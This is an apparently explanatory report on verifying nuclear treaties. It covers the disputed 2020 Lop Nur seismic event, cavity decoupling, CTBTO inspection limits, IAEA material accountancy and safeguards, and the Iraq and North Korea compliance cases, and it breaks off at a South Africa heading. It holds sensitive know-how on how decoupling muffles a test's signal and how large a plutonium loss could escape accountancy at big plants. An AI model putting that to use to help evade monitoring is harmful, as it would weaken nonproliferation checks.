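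The 2020 case became public on 6 February 2026, when DiNanno, by then an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), the official text of the speech, gives the day of the 2020 test but no hour, location or yield.

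According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary for arms control, presented the technical case at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that PS23, an International Monitoring System station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that Yeaw ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake. He would not estimate the yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases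 new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

The Chinese foreign ministry had already called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and described it as a pretext for new American tests. China had some grounds for calling it a pretext. In October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno raised that announcement immediately before accusing China.

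China's ambassador in Vienna also cited the CTBTO. On 6 February Robert Floyd, its executive secretary, had said that the network did not detect any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. Ambassador Li Song told the media that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). That claim was too strong, because Floyd had said in the same statement that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and DiNanno was alleging a test that China had designed to look smaller.

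Eleven days later Floyd issued his second statement, about two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them earlier, and suggests that the Americans and the CTBTO may have been in contact between the two statements.

A simpler possibility is that analysts found the tremor only once they knew when to look. DiNanno had named only a day. Yeaw's claim pointed to a particular station, and Floyd's second statement opened with "the specific time". Once analysts know the minute, they can search one station's recording for a signal that routine processing would not have turned into an event, since the bulletin requires detections at three primary stations. Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a tremor too weak to classify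 isn't "consistent with" a test. Still, anyone who read only the first would have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing, and the Chinese ambassador argued as if that were true.

Floyd also changed his wording about the threshold. In his first statement he said that the network could *detect* explosions of 500 tonnes or more, and in his second that it could *identify* them. The second wording is more accurate, because the network had detected something about a hundred times smaller.

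Neither government disputed the recording itself. The Trump administration has opposed the test-ban treaty (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026), but it based its public case on a recording from one of the treaty's monitoring stations. China relied on the treaty organisation's initial assessment of data from the same network.

### What one station could show

In 1997, arrival times from several countries had been used to locate the event. In this case, the only usable recording came from Makanchi, in Kazakhstan. SWP reports that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, but the public argument is based on the Makanchi recording.

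Makanchi is an array, so its recording gives the direction of an event, and the delay between the P and S waves gives the distance, which is enough for a rough location. According to the Arms Control Association, the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They lie about 60 kilometres from each other, and an error of four or five degrees in the measured direction would shift an event by that much at this range. The coordinates therefore neither place the events at the test site nor rule it out. SWP and Yeaw both put the events beneath the site, but the published location is too imprecise to support that.

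NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal at the same minute. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the observations come mainly from one good station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he would not call the evidence conclusive.

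A stronger signal can settle whether an event was a nuclear test, even next to the test site. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 close to Lop Nur moved the ground about 110 times as much as the one in 2020. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared the 2022 event's waveforms with older recordings and found that they resembled the region's earthquakes more than China's past nuclear tests. China's ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026).

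### How a cavity hides an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tightly against the rock, and the explosion is called "coupled". The shock vaporises the nearest rock, crushes more of it and continues outward as seismic waves. To decouple the explosion, engineers set it off in the middle of a large cavity, where the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure stays too low to crack the rock. The walls give a little and spring back, and distant stations receive a much weaker signal.

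The pressure depends on the bomb's energy divided by the volume of the cavity, so the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. By the same rule, 200 tons would need a radius of nearly 12 metres, which means digging out and disposing of almost 7,000 cubic metres of rock. Ten kilotons would need a cavity about 86 metres across, and building one deep in hard rock without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

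In the best-known experiment, in Mississippi in 1966, the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear device, called Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a salt dome. According to a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that Liang cites, the measured yield was about 70 times too low, or about 5 tons, the largest reduction on record. The report's estimate for cavities in other rock is a factor of only 20 to 40. Long cavities shaped like tunnels reduce the measured yield even less, by a factor of about 5 to 10, according to Kitov, whose figure is based on chemical explosions.

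For the Lop Nur signal, the formula from the previous section gives (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75 = −2.27 as the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons. That is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons of TNT, for a coupled explosion. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, and SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department. The formula comes from far larger explosions, so none of these figures is precise. The table multiplies them by the decoupling factors to show how large a hidden explosion would have been, in tons of TNT.

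| Where the explosion took place | Factor | If it looked like 3 tons | 5.4 tons | 10 tons | 15 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm contact with rock | 1 | 3 | 5.4 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 | 15–30 | 27–54 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 110–215 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 380 | 700 | 1,050 |

The middle estimates give roughly 100 to 400 tons for a large cavity, and SWP estimates 200 to 400. The range is wide because the yield estimate depends more on the cavity than on the seismology, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether there was a cavity. The salt row is doubtful because of the site's geology. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Rodgers and Bermudez consider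 the site well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But Liang writes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other types of rock, where the lower factors would apply.

The 500-ton threshold refers to an explosion's apparent size. Five hundred tons in firm contact with hard rock would give a magnitude of about 4.2, and the 2020 signal was some 30 times weaker. A 200-ton explosion would fall below the threshold even without a cavity to muffle it, and a decoupled explosion of more than 500 tons could too.

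Weapon designers could still learn from such tests. According to the National Academies report, they could use explosions below 100 tons for safety tests and to develop simple low-yield fission bombs, and explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton to help improve implosion designs. China has carried out 45 announced tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China would gain more from each new one. This gives Beijing a motive but is not evidence of what happened on that day in June.

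### An explosion, an earthquake or a quarry blast?

SWP presents the fullest public argument for a test. It takes the two signals 12 seconds apart to be an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and holds that neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast would look like that. It then reasons that an explosion of 200 to 400 tons is too powerful for the chemical and subcritical experiments that the treaty permits, so a nuclear explosion is likely. (A subcritical experiment uses plutonium but does not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.)

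The last step is circular, because the figure of 200 to 400 tons assumes that China had dug a large cavity to hide a nuclear test. Without the cavity, about 5 to 10 tons of ordinary explosive, or a small earthquake, could have produced the signal. The collapse is also a problem for the argument, because a cavity muffles an explosion well only if its walls stay more or less intact. One that fell in after 12 seconds would probably have muffled the blast less, which would lower the estimated yield. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two closely spaced jolts can also be earthquakes. Christopher Wright, who had modelled the winds for the alleged North Korean test of 2010, told the magazine that nothing in the published signal pointed uniquely to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

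Kitov tried to find the event by reprocessing the network's data. He knew the date but not the hour, so he searched three days, 21 to 23 June, in an area of western China that includes Lop Nur. He used the waveforms of 76 earlier events from the region as templates. The search produced 30 weak events, 12 of them on 22 June. The CTBTO's bulletin had listed only one of the 30, a magnitude 3.87 event about 80 minutes after the disputed one and far north-west of the test site. Twenty happened between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which Kitov took as a sign of open-pit mining and other industry.

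He found that this region has many seismic events too small for the official bulletin, so a weak signal on a given day is not remarkable. The disputed event, at 09:18 UTC, also occurred during the working hours when most of the others did. But a small test could easily pass among so many unreported events. The method works best for events close to earlier ones in the catalogue, so it might miss an explosion in a place with no template. Liang cites two Livermore specialists who wrote in 2020 that templates from known nuclear tests might let the network detect new tests of a few tons or less at the same sites.

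Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the event. They saw no significant change, but they had only two images of one part of a very large site. Later pictures show new tunnels, drilling rigs and shafts, and one imagery analyst told *Science* that two of the shafts were most likely for nuclear tests. Construction after 2020 is relevant to what China may be planning, but it is weak evidence about what happened on 22 June. According to SWP, similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

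The US government may know more than it has published. Cohen and Atwood's *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push* cites sources who said that American agencies believe China has carried out at least one covert explosive test in recent years. Radioactive gas that an aircraft collected near Lop Nur, or an intercepted conversation, would be far stronger evidence than the seismic signal, but no such evidence has appeared in public. By 17 February no other government had confirmed the accusation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a note from the Polish research institute PISM. An explosion is possible, but the public evidence doesn't justify calling it the only possibility, as Yeaw nearly did.

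### What an inspection could have settled

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked the Chinese government for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO, and then requested an on-site inspection. The treaty gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on a request, and inspectors should reach the country within six days of the request. They can stay for up to 130 days.

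Radioactive gas would have been the most telling evidence. Besides xenon, inspectors would look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock. It has a half-life of 35 days and very little of it occurs naturally, so finding a lot of it in the soil above a tunnel would point strongly to a nuclear explosion. Inspectors could also set up seismometers to record small aftershocks, measure gravity and electrical resistance to find hidden cavities, and finally drill for fission products.

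Choosing where to inspect would have been a serious difficulty. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. No circle of that size could include both the test site and the CTBTO's coordinates, or even both of the CTBTO's points. The requesting state would have had to choose an area, probably with the help of its own satellites. If the inspectors had found fresh argon-37 at the right tunnel, there would have been little left to dispute. If they had found nothing, China would have been cleared only for the area they had searched.

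Speed would have mattered just as much. The United States made its accusation five years and seven months after the event, and argon-37 decays to less than a thousandth of its original amount within a year. A team arriving now could still look for a cavity and, if it knew where, drill for longer-lived products such as caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years.

Osugi suggests that announcing large explosions in advance could also prevent such suspicions. The treaty includes a voluntary scheme for this, but it applies only to chemical blasts of 300 tonnes or more. If the Lop Nur event was a quarry blast of a few tonnes, the scheme would not have covered it.

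Better seismic data might have been enough to settle the question. Richards noted in *Science* that the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, most of it closed to outsiders, and urged China to point foreign scientists to the relevant recordings. Even two or three stations within a few hundred kilometres would have let analysts locate the event properly and compare its P and S waves from several sides, as in the Kara Sea case. Foreign experts would then have had to confirm that the recordings were genuine. According to Financial News (2026), Yeaw complained that Beijing had also refused to allow a monitoring station as close to Lop Nur as the existing one is to the American test site in Nevada.

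### Talks and a tunnel experiment

Neither government dropped its position during 2026, but they began to talk. On 24 September, the day Xi Jinping visited the White House, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had been raising the suspected tests with China in confidential meetings. Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, relays that the meetings took place around multilateral gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that the Americans had asked China to respond to the allegations.

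Six days later the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, carried out its decoupling experiment in a tunnel at the old Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) called a decoupled explosion "the type of test" that China had conducted in 2020. Engineers used chemical explosives and radiotracers, which are substances whose movement they can follow. They recorded the result with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. The data should improve the models American analysts use to judge faint signals like the one from Makanchi, but will do little to persuade China while the United States runs the experiment, owns the data and makes the accusation.

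According to reports in October, the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities. China proposed the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) relays that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, and that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. Under President Biden, the United States had invited observers from the other nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

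As of early December 2026, the dispute over the alleged test on 22 June 2020 was unresolved. A visit to the tunnels at Lop Nur might help to settle it if the visitors could bring instruments and choose where to point them, but a tour of a weapons laboratory would not.

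## How does the IAEA check a state's nuclear declarations?

IAEA inspectors start with a state's own account of its nuclear material and try to find out whether it is true, whereas CTBTO analysts start with a signal and try to explain it. Seismic waves can reach stations in other countries, but a distant station cannot detect plutonium in a steel tank, so the IAEA has to send people and instruments to where the material is. The agency checks the state's account for "correctness" (whether the figures are right) and "completeness" (whether anything has been left out), and the two checks need different methods.

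The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT defines the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". As Alvira points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, the agency therefore does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. Signs that material may have gone somewhere the state cannot explain are enough. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists three things that inspectors try to detect: removal of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared nuclear material or activities elsewhere in the country.

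### Balancing the books

Each state keeps a register of its nuclear material and uses it to report to the IAEA. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the operator of each plant lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material there. The US Office of Technology Assessment compared the inspectors' job to a bank auditor's in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

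At a power reactor, the audit is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. The audit is much harder at plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas. These include enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted about 25 such plants in operation worldwide.

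The audit of such a plant usually covers a year and goes through four steps:

1. The operator measures all the material in the plant at the start.
2. During the year the operator records everything that comes in and goes out.
3. At the end the operator stops the plant, cleans out the equipment and measures what is there.
4. Inspectors make their own measurements and compare them with the operator's.

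The difference between what the books show and what the operator finds is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = starting inventory + receipts − removals − final inventory

A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg should end the year with 250 kg. If the operator finds only 210 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg.

An operator who was diverting plutonium could report a false inventory that made the MUF come out at zero, so inspectors take their own measurements. They can check a random sample of the material. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, and the host would have to tamper with at least ten of them to remove enough plutonium for a bomb. An inspector who picks 259 cans at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. Inspectors can check most cans from outside with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, and they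 send small samples to a laboratory for more precise results. At Rokkasho in Japan, the agency helps to run a laboratory on the site.

Small false entries spread over many cans are harder to find, because each one looks like ordinary measurement error. Agency staff therefore also run a statistical test of whether the operator's figures as a whole agree with the inspectors'. They do this for every bulk plant that holds or processes more than a bomb's worth of material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

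Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, even at a plant where nothing has been stolen or diverted. Powder sticks in the cracks and corners of the equipment, some plutonium ends up in scrap and waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. Theft or diversion would produce the same kind of gap between the recorded and measured amounts.

### How much could go missing unnoticed?

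The agency calls the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb a *significant quantity*. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of that isotope. For natural or low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. It may allow more time in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

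Many analysts think the IAEA's thresholds are too high. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the US Department of Energy had declared 4 kg of plutonium enough for a weapon. But the IAEA already struggles to detect a loss of 8 kg at a large plant.

Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about as much as Japan designed Rokkasho to handle. If the measurements of that flow have a standard deviation of 1%, then the MUF of an honest plant will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kg. The agency has to choose how large a MUF should raise the alarm. To keep false alarms down to 5%, it has to put the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is about 132 kg. If somebody took exactly 132 kg, the alarm would go off only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance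 of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

smallest loss detected with 95% probability = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of MIT made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). A loss of 8 kg is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The difficulty grows with plant size because the error is a percentage of the flow, while the amount needed for a bomb stays at 8 kg.

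Measuring more often helps because less material passes through the plant between balances. The table applies the same formula to shorter periods.

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 33% |
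| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | Over 99% |

Miller also found that weekly balances could detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But stopping, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators could not do this every week. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator instead uses detectors to estimate how much material is inside the running equipment. The table leaves out the error in those estimates, which at a real plant could easily be larger than the error in a week's flow. Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year at a plant where no material was being diverted. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

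Frequent balances are also less effective against slow theft. Stealing 8 kg evenly over a year means taking 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Inspectors could add up the 52 weekly results, and if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so a total loss of a little over 36 kg could be detected. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they do not cancel, and the threshold goes back up to 263 kg.

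### Plants whose books did not balance

At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, so much powder stuck to the equipment that the material unaccounted for (MUF) reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator had built a system to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or some 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was inside the equipment, the IAEA could not use those measurements to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The cleaning and new equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

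Japan reported in 2003 that the reprocessing plant on the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel sent there was estimated to contain. Japan later attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those figures so precisely, since plutonium in cladding and waste is hard to measure.

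An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, which Euratom inspected rather than the IAEA, tested material accountancy. A pipe leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. The first warning came from the plant's material accounts, ahead of the safety instruments, but only eight months after the leak began. Four years earlier, plant and Euratom officials had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational.

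A balanced account at a large plant therefore cannot rule out the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium, so the IAEA needs other ways to detect such a loss. None of this is evidence that anybody stole plutonium.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Once inspectors have measured a container, they don't need to measure it again if they know nobody has opened it since. To establish this, they attach a seal that nobody can remove without leaving a trace, or point a camera at the storage area. An unbroken record of this kind is called *continuity of knowledge*. It also helps detect theft of small amounts over time, because a camera can record the removal of 154 grams as well as 8 kg.

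In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua. Inspectors used to remove the older metal seals and send them to headquarters for examination, but they can check the newer type on the spot. Electronic seals record when someone opens them. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask. Some instruments send their data straight to the agency's offices. At seven facilities in Canada, software now picks out the relevant camera images, which greatly reduces the time inspectors spend looking at irrelevant ones.

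Seals and cameras work best for material that stays still. Operators can seal a tank of plutonium solution, and cameras can record spent fuel moving from the storage pool to the cell where machines chop it up. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all. The IAEA still depends on the nuclear material accounts for the parts they cannot cover.

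Continuity of knowledge is also easy to lose and hard to restore. In Ukraine, remote monitoring has helped the agency maintain it at plants that inspectors could not always reach during the war. In Iran, the agency lost it after the attacks of June 2025. A year later, the agency reported that its "loss of continuity of knowledge" at the damaged facilities needed urgent attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. It estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was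 missing. If the seals are broken, inspectors will have to measure everything again, and the new measurements cannot show where any missing material went.

### What a piece of cloth can pick up

Accountancy, seals and cameras cover material the agency knows about. To look for other material, inspectors wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths. Any plant that handles uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles, which settle on walls, floors and machines and remain there for years despite cleaning. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains enough atoms for a laboratory to measure its isotopes.

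If a state declares that an enrichment plant has never gone above 5% uranium-235, a single particle at 40% contradicts it. But the particle does not show who made the material, or where, because particles travel on clothes and second-hand machinery. Inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, and the agency later judged that most of them had probably arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The particles still led inspectors to purchases that Iran had not declared.

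The agency codes samples so that the laboratories don't know which country each sample comes from. It has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also uses a network of 26 others, including laboratories in the United States, Russia and China. Each is qualified for particular kinds of analysis. The agency regularly sends the same material to several of them to compare their results. A specialist might still guess the origin of an unusual sample, but would find it hard to falsify a result while another country's laboratory was measuring the same material.

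### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium just once, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods in March 1990. Inspectors visited the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, wiped the equipment, and sampled the plutonium and the waste.

The date of separation was the easiest part of the declaration to check. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single operation should give a single date, but the Yongbyon samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

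The waste provided a separate check, because traces of plutonium left in it should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium that the operator extracted. That mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, since the share of heavier isotopes grows with time. At Yongbyon the mixes did not match, so some of the waste must have come from extracting plutonium that the inspectors had not seen, and some of the plutonium must have come from an operation whose waste they had not seen.

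This evidence was strong because the North Koreans would have had to falsify the americium and plutonium isotopes consistently in samples from several places. The isotopes gave the dates and the type of fuel, but not the amount of undeclared plutonium, which could have been anything from grams to kilograms. To narrow that range, the agency needed to see the reactor's operating records and the sites where it suspected North Korea had stored more waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two of those sites.

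### Looking beyond declared sites

By then the agency had also learned that Iraq, whose declared material it had inspected for years, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites where inspectors worked. In 1993 the agency began a reform to help it check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that states can sign in addition to their safeguards agreement.

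Under the protocol a state has to declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also visit other places to take environmental samples or to resolve a question. The state may hide commercial secrets, as long as it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors.

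Governments limited these powers. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, told Gevorgyan (2026) that negotiations took about 18 months and that many states refused some of the agency's proposals as infringements of their sovereignty. The protocol is also voluntary, and by the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Inspectors still have to know where to go. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden activity.

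### Putting the evidence together

To decide where to look, the agency combines the state's reports, the findings of inspectors and instruments, and information staff gather elsewhere. Krawec describes an internal database that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software estimates how relevant each item is, and an analyst responsible for the country confirms or discards it. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. If a state's scientists publish papers on a process the state says it isn't researching, or satellite images show new construction at a site it calls disused, staff can ask for an explanation or send inspectors.

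Governments also give the IAEA intelligence, often on condition that the agency does not show it to the accused state. Rauf told Gevorgyan that the agency cannot verify such information independently, so the intelligence can justify asking questions but not much more. This is the weakest part of the evidence because the accused state cannot respond to documents it has not seen.

Agency staff then analyse the routes each state could take to obtain material for a bomb. A state with reactors might, for example, divert spent fuel and reprocess it in a hidden plant. Staff estimate how long each route would take, and treat anything under two years as near-term. Short routes and the most sensitive materials get the most inspections. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped the agency work out how long a typical hidden plant would need to produce a significant quantity.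 By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

From these checks, the agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. When it covers all nuclear material and not only what the state declared, it is called the *broader conclusion*. The state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency must have found no sign that it has diverted declared material or holds undeclared material. In its report for 2025, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the same agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The broader conclusion does not prove that a state has nothing hidden, and the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible.

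Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it may carry out fewer checks at that state's declared plants. It reasons that diverted material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it, and it believes the state has none. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency might miss a hidden plant, or that the state might send the material to another country. Their objection is most serious for states with large plutonium plants, where the most material could go missing without showing up in the accounts. It matters much less for a state with a few power reactors and a pool of spent fuel that inspectors can count.

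A state can also fail to qualify for the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The war in Ukraine has kept inspectors from some of the material the government declared, so the agency again could not draw that conclusion for 2025, although it found no sign of diversion.

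## When have states accepted or rejected the IAEA's findings?

Inspectors record what they found and what a state would not let them see, and the director general passes their findings to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member governments vote on whether the state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement and whether to report it to the Security Council. The agency's staff have no vote. A government can therefore trust the inspectors' measurements, agree with the staff's interpretation of them and still vote against a finding of non-compliance.

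### The programme that inspectors missed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on its nuclear material. Israel did not trust these safeguards, and in June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a safeguarded Iraqi research reactor. The IAEA's Board condemned the attack. Inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year. They counted the declared reactor fuel and found it all there, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

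The IAEA's counts of Iraq's declared nuclear material were correct, but several thousand people were working on a bomb, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

The agency found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave the agency's inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. In June Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries leaving a military site. The lorries carried calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. The following month the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state.

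In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraqi officials also admitted that in August 1990 they had begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel and build one bomb within months. They were counting on the long gap between inspections.

In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" at places a state had not declared. It also asked states to hand over the designs of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as previously required. The agency also began to use intelligence from its members.

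### North Korea: strong evidence, no inspection

North Korea soon tested the Board's new policy on special inspections. The samples from Yongbyon had shown that it had separated plutonium more often than it declared, and it would not let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded a special inspection of both. The United States let him show the Board satellite photographs, which suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites. North Korea replied that the sites were ordinary military facilities and that the agency was serving American interests. In March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

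On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2 and reported it to the Security Council. China voted against. When the Council asked North Korea in May to let inspectors in, China abstained, because it wanted the dispute settled through talks.

North Korea never accepted the IAEA's findings. It offered innocent explanations for the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste, but did not release the reactor records that could have supported them. In spring 1994 it also removed the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they wanted. Analysis of those rods would have shown whether the reactor still held its original fuel, and so whether North Korea could have reprocessed an earlier load. Blix told the Security Council that the agency had lost the chance to find out.

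Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under the agency's watch in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. It did not have to account for its past nuclear activities until shortly before the key reactor parts arrived. The US government had accepted the agency's verdict but thought that stopping new plutonium production was more urgent than settling how much plutonium North Korea already had. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, and they never visited the two waste sites.

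### South Africa: a state that opened its books

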